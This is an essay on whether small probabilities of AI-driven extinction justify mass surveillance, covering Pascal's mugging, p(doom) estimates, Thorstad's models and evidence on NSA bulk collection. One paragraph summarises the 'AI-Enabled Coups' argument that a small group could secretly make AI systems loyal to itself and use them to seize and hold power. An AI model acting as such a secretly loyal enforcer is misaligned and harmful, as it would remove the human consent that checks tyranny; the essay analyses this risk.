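A 1% chance of catastrophe is a serious concern under every theory. A person who believes that surveillance would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point may be wrong about surveillance, but isn't a fanatic. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* criticizes applying that term to any high-stakes argument, even if the probability is not small.

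Guarding against a one-in-a-million risk is ordinary prudence. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure themselves against risks of that size or take steps to prevent them. A government would ignore such a risk only if it adopted a threshold as high as Buffon's, and it would then have trouble justifying much of its aviation safety policy. It is harder to decide how much to give up to reduce a risk of this size. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives raises the value of a one-in-a-million reduction from thousands of lives to ten billion, and the dispute over fanaticism does not settle how many future people to expect or how much they count.

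At a probability of one in 10²⁰, the theories disagree completely, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose between them. Even after choosing a theory, a government would have to know that surveillance lowers the risk by one in 10²⁰ and doesn't raise it by two in 10²⁰, for example by provoking a war or hiding a mistake that open debate would have caught. No evidence could establish differences that small, so even a government willing to act on a tiny probability of an enormous loss would not know whether to introduce surveillance.

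A tyranny that lasted for a billion years would ruin the same 10¹⁶ lives that extinction would prevent, so the size of the future does not help the fanatic either. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the number of lives cancels, and we only have to compare how much surveillance changes the probability of each.

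## Is the risk from AI a tiny probability?

Critics of AI safety often call the fear of extinction a Pascal's wager. They mean that safety advocates multiply a tiny probability by a vast loss and demand that everyone act on the result. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* compares AI to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that Otto Rössler feared was dangerous, though most scientists dismissed his worries. It asks how high the risk of AI destroying humanity would have to be to outweigh the benefits.

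The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a related complaint in 2023, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes with some sympathy. He wrote that people who fear AI build "a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. A long chain of assumptions makes a conclusion less likely, but often by less than one might think. If ten independent assumptions are each 70% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 2.8%. For that chance to be one in a million, each assumption would have to be only about 25% likely.

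### Is several per cent a Pascalian number?

Most people who worry about AI answer that they think the risk is far too high to compare with Pascal's wager. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that the wager's problems are unlikely to affect work on a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, or even one a few orders of magnitude smaller.

Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, makes the same point with a joke about a door-to-door salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly but has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The range comes from the heads of two AI companies. Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%, and Dario Amodei has said 25%.

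A risk of 5% over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, roughly a sixth of the 1-in-300 chance of a house fire that Leigh used. Insuring a house against a fire risk that low would not be fanatical. No regulator would license an airliner with a 5% chance of crashing during its working life if the crash would kill everyone on Earth.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a 10% risk over a few decades would obviously make AI a top priority. They object that nobody has a sound basis for the 10% estimate, not that 10% is too small to matter.

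Others think the true figure may be very low. *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published by From the New World, defends people who assign very low probabilities to doom. One reader replied that he is reluctant to give any disaster scenario a probability of zero, and that when he adds the scenarios up, he gets a low but real risk. His method is sensible if he can tell small probabilities apart. Twenty scenarios at 0.1% each add up to about 2%, but if the right figure for each is 0.001%, the total is 0.02%.

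The exact percentage matters more for deciding how much to give up than for deciding whether to act. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* thinks that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for very similar policies, because either way we should try to make the risk hundreds or thousands of times smaller. That is reasonable for safeguards that require little sacrifice. But a measure that removes a tenth of the risk does 8.5 times as much good at 17% as at 2%, which could determine whether an expensive or oppressive measure is worthwhile.

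### Pinker against Alexander

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but stood by his claim that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". The risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents, according to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家*. Alexander estimated in June that there was a 20% chance of AI causing human extinction, according to the same report.

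Alexander replied that each generation of language models has been more intelligent than the last, and that there is no compelling reason to expect progress to stop before it reaches human level. If he is right, one step on the way to catastrophe is likely, but that does not show that the later steps are likely too.

In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) pointed out that Alexander had put the risk at one in five in one post and one in three in another. Pinker compared these estimates unfavourably with a betting market, where Marco Rubio had a smaller chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. That bet will be settled within two years, but Alexander, as Pinker observes, has given no date for extinction. A few days later Pinker appeared on Shermer's podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), which was introduced with the question of where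 such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

Alexander and Pinker disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and neither defends Pascal's wager. Alexander thinks the danger is large, so he does not need a theory that gives weight to tiny probabilities. Pinker finds the scenarios preposterous. If the true risk were one in a billion, the expected loss among people now alive would be about eight deaths, and Alexander would have little reason to want the international slowdown he supports.

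### A large danger and a small difference

However, a high p(doom) does not fully answer the Pascal charge. Suppose astronomers say that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to stop it by magic in exchange for your wallet. Even though the danger is high, you would be foolish to pay, because the chance that your money would prevent the impact is minute.

The same can be true of a sincere campaigner. Suppose the risk of extinction by AI is 5%, and a treaty would halve it to 2.5%. The treaty has a 2% chance of adoption, and one campaigner working full time raises that chance by one in 100,000, from 2% to 2.001%. The campaigner's work then lowers the risk of extinction by

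> 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00000025

or 2.5 in ten million. The danger is 1 in 20, but the chance that this person prevents it is only 1 in 4 million.

| Who acts | Chance of adoption rises | Reduction in the risk of extinction | Expected lives saved, people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One campaigner | From 2% to 2.001% | 2.5 in ten million | About 2,100 |
| 1,000 campaigners | From 2% to 3% | 2.5 in ten thousand | 2.1 million |
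| Governments that agree to adopt it | From 2% to 100% | 2.45 in a hundred | 203 million |

Saving 2,100 lives in expectation is a very good use of a career, even without counting future people. Whether that career is a Pascalian bet depends on how small a probability must be before a person ignores it. A chance of 1 in 4 million is far below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but 500 million times higher than Monton's.

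The example also shows how easily people can overstate their influence. Gowers writes that Jacob Tsimerman, who founded the institute for mathematical work on AI safety, readily admits that a treaty would probably do far more than mathematicians can. But if a treaty would halve a 5% risk and has a 2% chance of adoption, it reduces the risk by only 0.05 percentage points in expectation. The mathematicians' hypothetical 0.1% is twice that, if it means percentage points. So either treaties are much more promising than in this example, or 0.1 points is a lot to hope for from one institute.

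### Should we judge small chances together?

Voting is the usual example of a tiny chance that sensible people take seriously. Suppose ten million people vote in an election between two candidates, and the better one is equally likely to receive any number of votes from 4.5 million to 5.5 million. One more vote has about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would make each of 20 million residents $100 better off, that vote has an expected value of $2,000, which is a good return for an hour of the voter's time.

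Someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes gets the same answer whether they consider contributions one at a time or together, provided the contributions are additive. In the treaty example, each of the 1,000 campaigners saves about 2,100 expected lives, and together they save 2.1 million. The choice matters only to people who ignore small probabilities. If the campaigners ignored probabilities below one in a million, each would stay at home, although all would agree the campaign was worthwhile.

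That seems a good reason to judge the campaign as a whole. But doing so means counting all 1,000 careers that the campaigners give up. It is also unclear whom to include. A person could make almost any chance look large by counting themselves among a million others, without becoming any more useful.

Campaigning also differs from voting because a campaigner may do harm by accident, whereas a voter knows which candidate the ballot will help. Suppose a campaigner has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the treaty adopted and a 1 in 125,000 chance of annoying enough politicians to sink it. The net effect is 1 in 500,000, a fifth of the original figure. If the chance of sinking the treaty were slightly higher than the chance of getting it adopted, the campaigner would be making extinction more likely. Judging 1,000 such people together would not help, because their mistakes would add up too.

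### Does a high risk make survival more valuable?

The figures so far include only people now alive. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction weakens the case for reducing that risk for the sake of future generations, because a dangerous world probably does not have a long future to protect. People who make that case often assume that a high risk strengthens it.

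In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The number of centuries humanity can expect to complete is

> (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

This is four centuries if r is 20% and 999 centuries if r is 0.1%. The table shows the value of reducing the risk in this century alone by 0.1 percentage points, assuming ten billion people live in each century.

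| Risk in every century | Centuries humanity can expect to complete | Value of a 0.1-point cut this century | In expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.005 centuries | 50 million |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 centuries | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 century | 10 billion |

Reducing risk by the same number of percentage points is worth 200 times less in the most dangerous world than in the safest. That reduction may be easier to achieve in the most dangerous world, but even then a high risk is not an argument for prevention, because halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%.

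This is easy to miss in Bostrom's sum because it uses the cumulative risk over a billion years, and even a tiny reduction in that requires an enormous reduction in the risk in every century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, works out how low the risk must be for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving a billion years. It would have to fall to about 1.8 in a million per century (he gives 1.6) and stay there for ten million centuries. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many of the same writers estimate for this century.

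A related mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity after we have prevented one disaster. Thorstad reexamines a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one of their models, this costs between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Allowing for a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in each century raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000.

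A donor who could save a year of life for about $100 by funding global health would do that instead. The comparison matters less for governments, many of which value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. Thorstad's estimate also depends on how many people will live in future centuries. He cites projections that, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Even with 30 billion, extinction would be less than five times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

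### The time of perils

People who believe that the risk is high now and that the future is astronomically valuable usually expect the danger to pass, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Their view requires the risk to fall both soon and very far. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then drops permanently to 0.1%, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries (one draft has 160 in its text, but its table and formula give 16). If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries.

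Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to concentrate on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy the time they have left.

Several people have suggested reasons the danger might pass. Toby Ord, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, hopes that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague. One wise step would be for countries to act as one, but China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population, so unity would make safety less than seven times as important to their governments.

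Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed argument, using a model in which people should spend more on safety as they become richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that the model depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast enough. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who fear AI and engineered pandemics think the danger comes from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could steer one towards it.

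Another hope is that humanity will spread into space, which Rendall (2024) raises against Thorstad in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in that century would be about one in ten million. But the risks from AI might not be independent, since software can travel between settlements by radio.

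AI might also end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage every other risk, an argument Thorstad leaves open. One could defend permanent surveillance in the same way. In his simple model, cutting the risk in every future century from 20% to 2% would be worth 45 centuries.

A defender of the long-term view can also reply that we do not have to be sure the danger will pass. Suppose you are 99% confident that the risk will remain at 20% a century, and 1% confident that it will fall to one in a million after this century. If humanity survives this century, you should then expect it to last about 10,000 more centuries on average, and nearly all of that average comes from the 1% chance that the risk falls. If you gave that outcome a one-in-a-million chance instead, the average would be only about six centuries. The comparison with Pascal fits this version of the argument much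 better, because this version can depend on a small chance of an enormous future even when extinction itself is quite likely.

### Who can ignore a small chance?

A person can reasonably decline to work on AI safety without thinking that AI is safe, because their chance of making a difference may be one in millions and the same effort might do more good elsewhere. But someone who does the work despite those odds is acting much like a voter. It would be fair to call them a victim of Pascal's mugging only if the probability were far lower or there were no good evidence that the work helps at all.

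The governments of the United States and China cannot use the same excuse. If American support raised the treaty's chance of adoption from 2% to 30%, it would lower the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points, saving about 58 million lives in expectation. A small country whose signature hardly mattered would be closer to the individual's position. The larger governments cannot rely on Thorstad's arguments either, because the 58 million figure counts only people who are already alive. His arguments do apply to a government that wants to justify harsh measures by appealing to trillions of people who may never exist.

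If p(doom) really is several per cent, neither governments nor individuals can dismiss it as too small to matter. A critic who thinks the risk is one in a million would have to show that an estimate of 5% is 50,000 times too high. But even a 5% risk doesn't justify putting cameras on everyone without evidence that the cameras would remove a worthwhile part of it.

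## Would mass surveillance lower the total risk?

Mass surveillance would make the world safer only if it found the people planning a catastrophe and created less danger than it removed. These people are hard to find because they are so rare.

### Can a detector find one plotter in a million?

Suppose that one person in a million is plotting mass destruction, roughly the share that Bostrom thinks would be willing to. Among 8.2 billion people, that makes 8,200 plotters. Suppose also that a surveillance system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. These rates are invented, and probably generous. The system would then produce

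> True alarms: 0.99 × 8,200 ≈ 8,100
>
> False alarms: 0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million
>
> Missed plotters: 0.01 × 8,200 = 82

A surveillance system that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 innocent people would flag about 1,000 of them for every plotter it caught, because innocent people outnumber plotters a million to one. Bostrom expected a terrified public to accept the jailing of a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To get down to that ratio, the system would have to wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 innocent people.

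An alarm doesn't have to lead to prison, though. In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, an officer first looks at the video. If the system raised 8.2 million false alarms every day and each took ten minutes to dismiss, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them, which is a small force for a whole planet. Officers could also apply a second test to everyone who failed the first. The table shows the effect of a second test and of two other changes.

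| System | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 8,118 | 82 | 1,010 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 8,118 | 82 | 101 |
| Two independent tests, each catching 99% and wrongly flagging 0.1% | 8,037 | 163 | 1 |
| Catches 99.99%, wrongly flags 1% | 8,199 | 1 | 10,001 |

A second test nearly eliminates the problem of false alarms, but it doubles the number of plotters who get through. Setting the system to flag people more readily would catch more plotters but raise more false alarms. If one plotter could kill everyone, missing just one would be enough for disaster. For even a 50% chance of catching every plotter, the system could miss no more than about one in 12,000.

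Time might help the police, because someone who needs a year to build a weapon gives them many chances to notice. If the system had an independent 50% chance of detecting each plotter every month, it would miss only one in 4,096 over a year, or two of the 8,200. But the chances would probably not be independent, since a plotter who fooled the cameras in January could do it the same way in February.

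There may also be far fewer than 8,200 active plotters, because many people who want to destroy the world never try. If there were only 82, the system would miss about one, but it would still flag 8.2 million innocent people, or about 100,000 for every plotter caught.

### What did bulk collection find in America?

The best public evidence on whether bulk surveillance finds plotters comes from the American telephone programme that Snowden exposed. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of nearly all calls handled by certain companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Once officials reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number has 100 contacts, three steps reach about a million numbers.

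The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, investigated the programme with access to classified files. Its chairman summarised the findings for Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014). The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

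Intelligence officials had compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism successes, 12 of which involved the telephone records. The Board examined all 12, placing some in more than one category:

- In seven, the records added or confirmed details about people or plots that investigators already knew of, and nearly always repeated what the FBI had found by other means.
- In five, they suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection to the United States.
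- In four, they helped the FBI decide which leads to follow first.
- In one, they pointed to the unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist organisation.

The bulk records did not directly help to discover or disrupt a plot in any of the 12 cases. Officials often cited the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway, but targeted surveillance stopped that attack. The NSA discovered the plan by monitoring a known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, whom Najibullah Zazi, a man near Denver, had emailed for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI then put Zazi under constant watch. The bulk records only corroborated information about an accomplice, months after the plot had collapsed.

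New America, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion from public sources. It studied how investigations began into 225 people whom the authorities had charged with terrorism offences or killed since September 2001. Informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence started most of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA snooping didn't make America much safer, report says*. President Obama had said the surveillance averted "at least 50 threats". New America called the government's claims "overblown and even misleading", as PBS's *NSA surveillance doesn't stop terrorism, report claims* (2014) reported.

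The bulk telephone records helped to start at most 1.8% of the cases (four people). Surveillance under Section 702, a law that lets the NSA intercept the communications of chosen foreigners abroad, started 4.4% (ten people), and other NSA surveillance started 1.3% (three people). So the targeted programme started more cases than the one that collected nearly everyone's records, although both numbers are small.

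### How good is the agencies' defence?

Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation's Recent NSA Report*, argues that New America studied the wrong people. Its sample consists of American citizens and residents, but the NSA spies on foreigners. If the agency breaks up a plot overseas, there may never be an American court case to count. Wittes compares this to judging a fire department by how often its work appears in arson trials.

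He also objects to counting only how cases begin. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, investigators would have wanted to know whether the bombers had been calling anyone abroad, even though they already knew who the bombers were. Finally, 24 of the 105 incidents on New America's list happened before 2006, when the court that oversees intelligence surveillance first approved the telephone programme under the law in question.

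The objection about dates changes little. If the early incidents involved a proportionate share of the people and none of the NSA's successes, removing them would raise the telephone programme's share from 1.8% to about 2.3%. The other objections are stronger, but they do little to show that bulk telephone records were useful. The Board read classified files and considered help at every stage of an investigation, and still found that the records had minimal value. It could not rule out that the records helped other countries or deterred people from plotting.

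In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system in which the phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to approved suspects. The agency still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to a report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). The short-lived system cost at least $100 million, and only two of the intelligence reports based on it contained information that the FBI did not already have. In a separate statement, some PCLOB members concluded that the programme was not worth its cost, but that a better-designed one with fewer legal restrictions might succeed.

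Section 702 has a stronger reputation. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that it covers nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year. Brad Knott, a Republican congressman who wants more protection for Americans, calls the law "undeniably useful" against foreign attacks. When it was about to expire in June 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that a lapse would be "devastating", and a senator cited a plot against a Taylor Swift concert in Vienna. Members of both parties nonetheless defeated a temporary extension (Tucker, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) dismisses the warnings as scaremongering, because the government could still ask a court for permission to monitor any specific person it had grounds to suspect.

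Even if Hegseth was right, the case for Section 702 does little to support universal surveillance. Intelligence officers choose its targets, about one person in 23,000 worldwide. Messages that Americans send to those targets also end up in the database, and Congress has argued for years over whether officials should need a court's approval to search for them.

### Does terrorism tell us anything about larger catastrophes?

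The telephone programme is a poor guide to the Panopticon in one respect, because call records contain much less information than continuous video. A camera around Zazi's neck would have shown him buying chemicals. Call records are most useful for finding groups, because they show who contacts whom. Someone working alone on a pathogen might not call anybody suspicious, so the records could be even less useful against the kind of attacker Bostrom fears most.

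The record also can't rule out a small benefit. New America's list contains 81 incidents from 2006 onwards. If bulk records had an independent 3% chance of being decisive in each, there would be an 8% chance that they were decisive in none. A measure that prevented 3% of a 10% risk of extinction would save about 25 million lives in expectation. Someone who multiplies probabilities by stakes can therefore accept that the programme found no plots and still want to keep collecting the records.

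But this argument applies equally to any measure that has failed 81 times, even a useless one. The evidence doesn't quite rule out the 3%, but it doesn't suggest it either. The 3% also covers only the danger from hidden plotters, not from companies and governments that build AI openly.

### Does AI make surveillance more accurate or only cheaper?

AI makes surveillance cheaper, because software can review recordings that no government could pay people to watch. But cheaper analysis doesn't always produce better results. In 2012 the NSA began to search telephone records automatically instead of waiting for an analyst to request each search. Its computers could then store the records of every call within three steps of any suspicious number. When the Board reviewed the programme a little over a year later, it found no plot that the programme had uncovered.

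AI has greatly reduced errors in some kinds of surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, looking for people on its watch lists, and reported only ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning everyone on Earth once would produce about 26,000 false alerts, compared with 8.2 million in the example above. The count of false alerts doesn't show how many wanted people the system missed.

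Matching a face to a photograph is also much easier than recognising an intention. The police know what the people on their lists look like, and an officer can check a match within minutes. They have no list of people who have secretly decided to start a pandemic, and such a person could use the same laboratory equipment as a vaccine researcher. Developers training a system to detect these people would have enormous amounts of video of ordinary life, but almost none of anyone preparing such an attack.

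Better AI might still help, because a system that understood every conversation as well as a good detective would probably find plotters whom a simple list of suspicious words would miss. The public evidence doesn't show how much better it would be, and governments could hardly measure its reliability in advance. To learn that a system misses 1% of plotters, they would have to test it on hundreds of real ones. Tests with actors might mislead them, because actors might give themselves away in ways that real plotters wouldn't.

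### What happens to people who think they are being watched?

The Board expected the telephone programme to discourage lawful activity. Medine told Congress that journalists' sources, whistleblowers and members of campaign groups would have less reason to trust that their contacts would stay confidential. Some would give up those contacts, and others would go to great trouble to hide them. The Board based this prediction on how people would reasonably behave, not on measurements.

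In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney published one of the first attempts to measure such a chilling effect. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles related to terrorism, such as those on al-Qaeda and car bombs, from early 2012 to the summer of 2014. After Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, views fell by roughly a fifth or more, depending on the method, and what had been a rising trend became a declining one. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall in the same way.

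The timing fits the theory that people had become afraid to read about terrorism, but view counts don't show why anyone stopped reading. The Boston bombing happened two months before the disclosures and may have raised the earlier counts. The study also measures a reaction to news about surveillance, and that reaction might fade as people get used to being watched. Fewer visits to an encyclopedia are also a modest harm compared with a catastrophe.

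The chilling effect of surveillance would matter more if it silenced people who could prevent a catastrophe. An engineer who thinks her company's AI is unsafe may need to speak to a journalist or a rival laboratory without her employer or government knowing. Several warnings about AI in 2026 came from people inside AI companies. Bostrom writes in a note that leaders with powerful surveillance might be more or less likely to make foolish decisions that lead to disastrous accidents. Such decisions could become more likely if the people who notice mistakes are afraid to mention them.

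### Could surveillance lead to permanent tyranny?

So far, tyrannies have ended sooner or later. In a 2008 essay called *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make one last. He argued that totalitarian regimes were stable while their leaders remained committed, but that successors often lacked that commitment, as happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao. Freer and richer countries abroad also showed people that a better life was possible. Technology could reduce the risk from succession, for example by helping a ruler live much longer or identify disloyal colleagues before they rose to power. A world government would leave no outside countries for people to compare with their own.

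Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one. These numbers are no better founded than estimates of p(doom). But if he is even roughly right, the greatest danger comes from combining surveillance with global governance, and Bostrom thinks stopping some threats would require both.

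AI could remove another limit on dictators, their need for other people's cooperation. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing a country has always depended on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. If AI systems did those people's jobs, a small group that controlled the systems would need hardly anyone's consent. The group might secretly make the systems loyal to itself, or keep the most capable ones for its own use. Finnveden and others had argued earlier that advanced AI could keep enforcing a regime's aims long after its founders died, which would solve the succession problem Caplan described.

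Bostrom raises a similar possibility in his paper's notes. An AI police force could suppress all resistance and robots could do the work, so a ruler willing to kill much of the population would no longer have to fear a revolt or a ruined economy. He thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive for killing, because a ruler who was safe and rich would have less to gain from it. That might reduce the risk of massacres, but it wouldn't help anyone remove the ruler.

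Universal surveillance would give such a regime a ready-made tool for finding opponents, though it would not create the regime by itself. It could also create more of the attackers it was built to stop, as Ćirković fears. He therefore wants governments to treat resistance to totalitarianism as a way of preventing catastrophes, and proposes helping people leave extremist movements. His own example shows the limits of this idea. In the novel from which he takes the Ye Wenjie effect, Ye's main accomplice is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of environmentalism, not dictatorship.

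### Do surveillance systems stay within their purpose?

Abuse can also arise less dramatically through mission creep, in which officials gradually find new uses for a system. For example, in 2020 Singapore's government introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which people had been near each other. Ministers promised to use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. By January 2021 nearly 80% of residents had joined. The government then told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it emerged that they had already tried to use it in a murder case.

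After an outcry, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime. The safeguards improved, but only after the government had broken its promise, and the police kept some of the access people had been told they would never have. This kind of expansion is hard to resist because solving a murder is a good aim. Bostrom himself counts lower crime as a benefit of the Panopticon.

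Congress wrote Section 215 of the Patriot Act to let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. From 2006 the US government relied on it for a telephone programme that gave the NSA, a different agency, the daily call records of people with no connection to any investigation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the law did not authorise this large extension of state power. But officials ran the programme mostly in good faith. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used the records to harass or blackmail people, and it blamed most breaches of the rules on the system's size and complexity.

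Even if the government that builds a permanent surveillance system uses it in good faith, a later one may not. If a new government took office every four years, and each had a 1% chance of using the system to impose permanent tyranny, the chance of this happening within a century would be about 22%.

### Adding up both sides

Suppose surveillance would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from 10% to 9%, but would raise the risk of permanent tyranny by two points. Suppose also that such a tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The net benefit is

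> 0.01 × 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 0

The harm from tyranny cancels the 82 million expected lives saved, but that result depends on how bad tyranny is. If tyranny is a tenth as bad as extinction, surveillance could raise the risk of tyranny by up to ten percentage points before the harm cancelled the benefit. If it is nine-tenths as bad, the limit is 1.1 points.

Bostrom has two replies. The first is that a careful system built in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse system built in panic. Suppose the careful system has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Without it, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will frighten governments into building a hasty one, which would have a 15% chance of ending in tyranny. The risk without the careful system is then

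> 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

or 3%, so building it lowers the risk of tyranny by one point. The conclusion reverses if the chance of such a panic is below about 13%. The reply also assumes that the careful system would stay careful. After the same disaster, frightened governments might remove its safeguards, and they would then have a working network of cameras instead of having to build one. Bostrom concedes in another note that a good system might inspire others to build similar ones without its democratic protections, and that flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation.

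His second reply is that some extra risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. This is correct as arithmetic. If surveillance cut the risk of extinction by three percentage points but raised the risk of tyranny by two, and tyranny counted as half as bad as extinction, the net gain would be two points, or 164 million expected lives. Anyone who rejects that trade in principle must think that tyranny is much more than half as bad as extinction, or that the question can't be settled with numbers. But a three-point cut is doubtful, given how little the telephone programme found.

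A fuller sum would include every danger that surveillance might affect. The table uses invented figures and assumes the risks are small enough to add together.

| Danger | Weight | Risk without surveillance | Risk with surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through an attack by a small group | 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Extinction after losing control of AI | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| Extinction through war or a concealed accident | 1 | 1% | 1.3% |
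| Permanent tyranny | 0.5 | 1% | 3% |
| Weighted total | | 11.5 points | 11.3 points |

In this example, surveillance stops three-quarters of the attacks it was built to stop, but it lowers the total risk by only 0.2 percentage points. It would slightly increase the total if it raised the risk of tyranny to 3.5% instead of 3%, or if it cut the risk of attacks to 1% instead of 0.5%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within half a point, so with figures like these nobody could know whether surveillance helps or harms.

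### Why is doubt about the direction different?

Most arguments about p(doom) are about how large the danger is. If a measure only reduces risk, uncertainty about the size of the danger affects how much the measure is worth, but not whether it helps. A vaccine factory that would remove a tenth of the risk from pandemics helps whether that risk is 10% or 0.1%, although at 0.1% it may not be worth the money.

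Mass surveillance could raise or lower the total risk, and larger stakes don't help determine which. If it is equally likely to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point or raise it by one, the expected benefit is zero. This is true whether extinction means the loss of eight billion lives or Bostrom's 10¹⁶, because the number of lives multiplies the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

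The two kinds of doubt do interact. Call the risk of extinction p and the share of it that surveillance removes e. Call the added probability of permanent tyranny t, and its badness compared with extinction s. The net benefit is then

> p × e − t × s

The harm from tyranny doesn't depend on p, so if surveillance works, its benefit can outweigh that harm when the danger is large enough. The table again assumes that surveillance adds two points to the risk of tyranny and that tyranny is half as bad as extinction, so it subtracts one point in every case.

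| Risk of extinction | Net benefit if surveillance removes a tenth of it | Net benefit if surveillance has no effect on it | Net benefit if surveillance increases it by a twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.9 points | −1 point | −1.05 points |
| 10% | 0 | −1 point | −1.5 points |
| 20% | +1 point | −1 point | −2 points |
| 50% | +4 points | −1 point | −3.5 points |

If surveillance removes a tenth of the risk, the dispute over p(doom) matters because surveillance is harmful at 1% and beneficial at 20%. If it has no effect on the risk, even a p(doom) of 50% can't justify it.

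Someone who can't tell which of these is right can average them. A person who thinks surveillance is equally likely to remove 10% of the risk or increase it by 5% should expect it to remove 2.5% of the risk on average. On that estimate, p(doom) would have to exceed 40% before the benefit outweighed the added risk of tyranny. Someone convinced that surveillance makes catastrophe more likely, by silencing critics or radicalising its victims, should oppose it more strongly the higher their p(doom).

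## Do rights and democratic legitimacy limit what a risk can justify?

Even if mass surveillance lowered the total risk, counting tyranny and every other danger it might bring, many people would still oppose it. They think a government may not watch innocent people just because the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. For them, expected value is the wrong test of a policy, or at least not the only one.

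### Rights as constraints

A surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy visitor and giving them her organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong, even though it would save more lives than it took. According to deontological theories, it is wrong because the visitor has a right not to be killed. That right limits what others may do to her even for a good end, and is not just another harm to weigh against the benefits.

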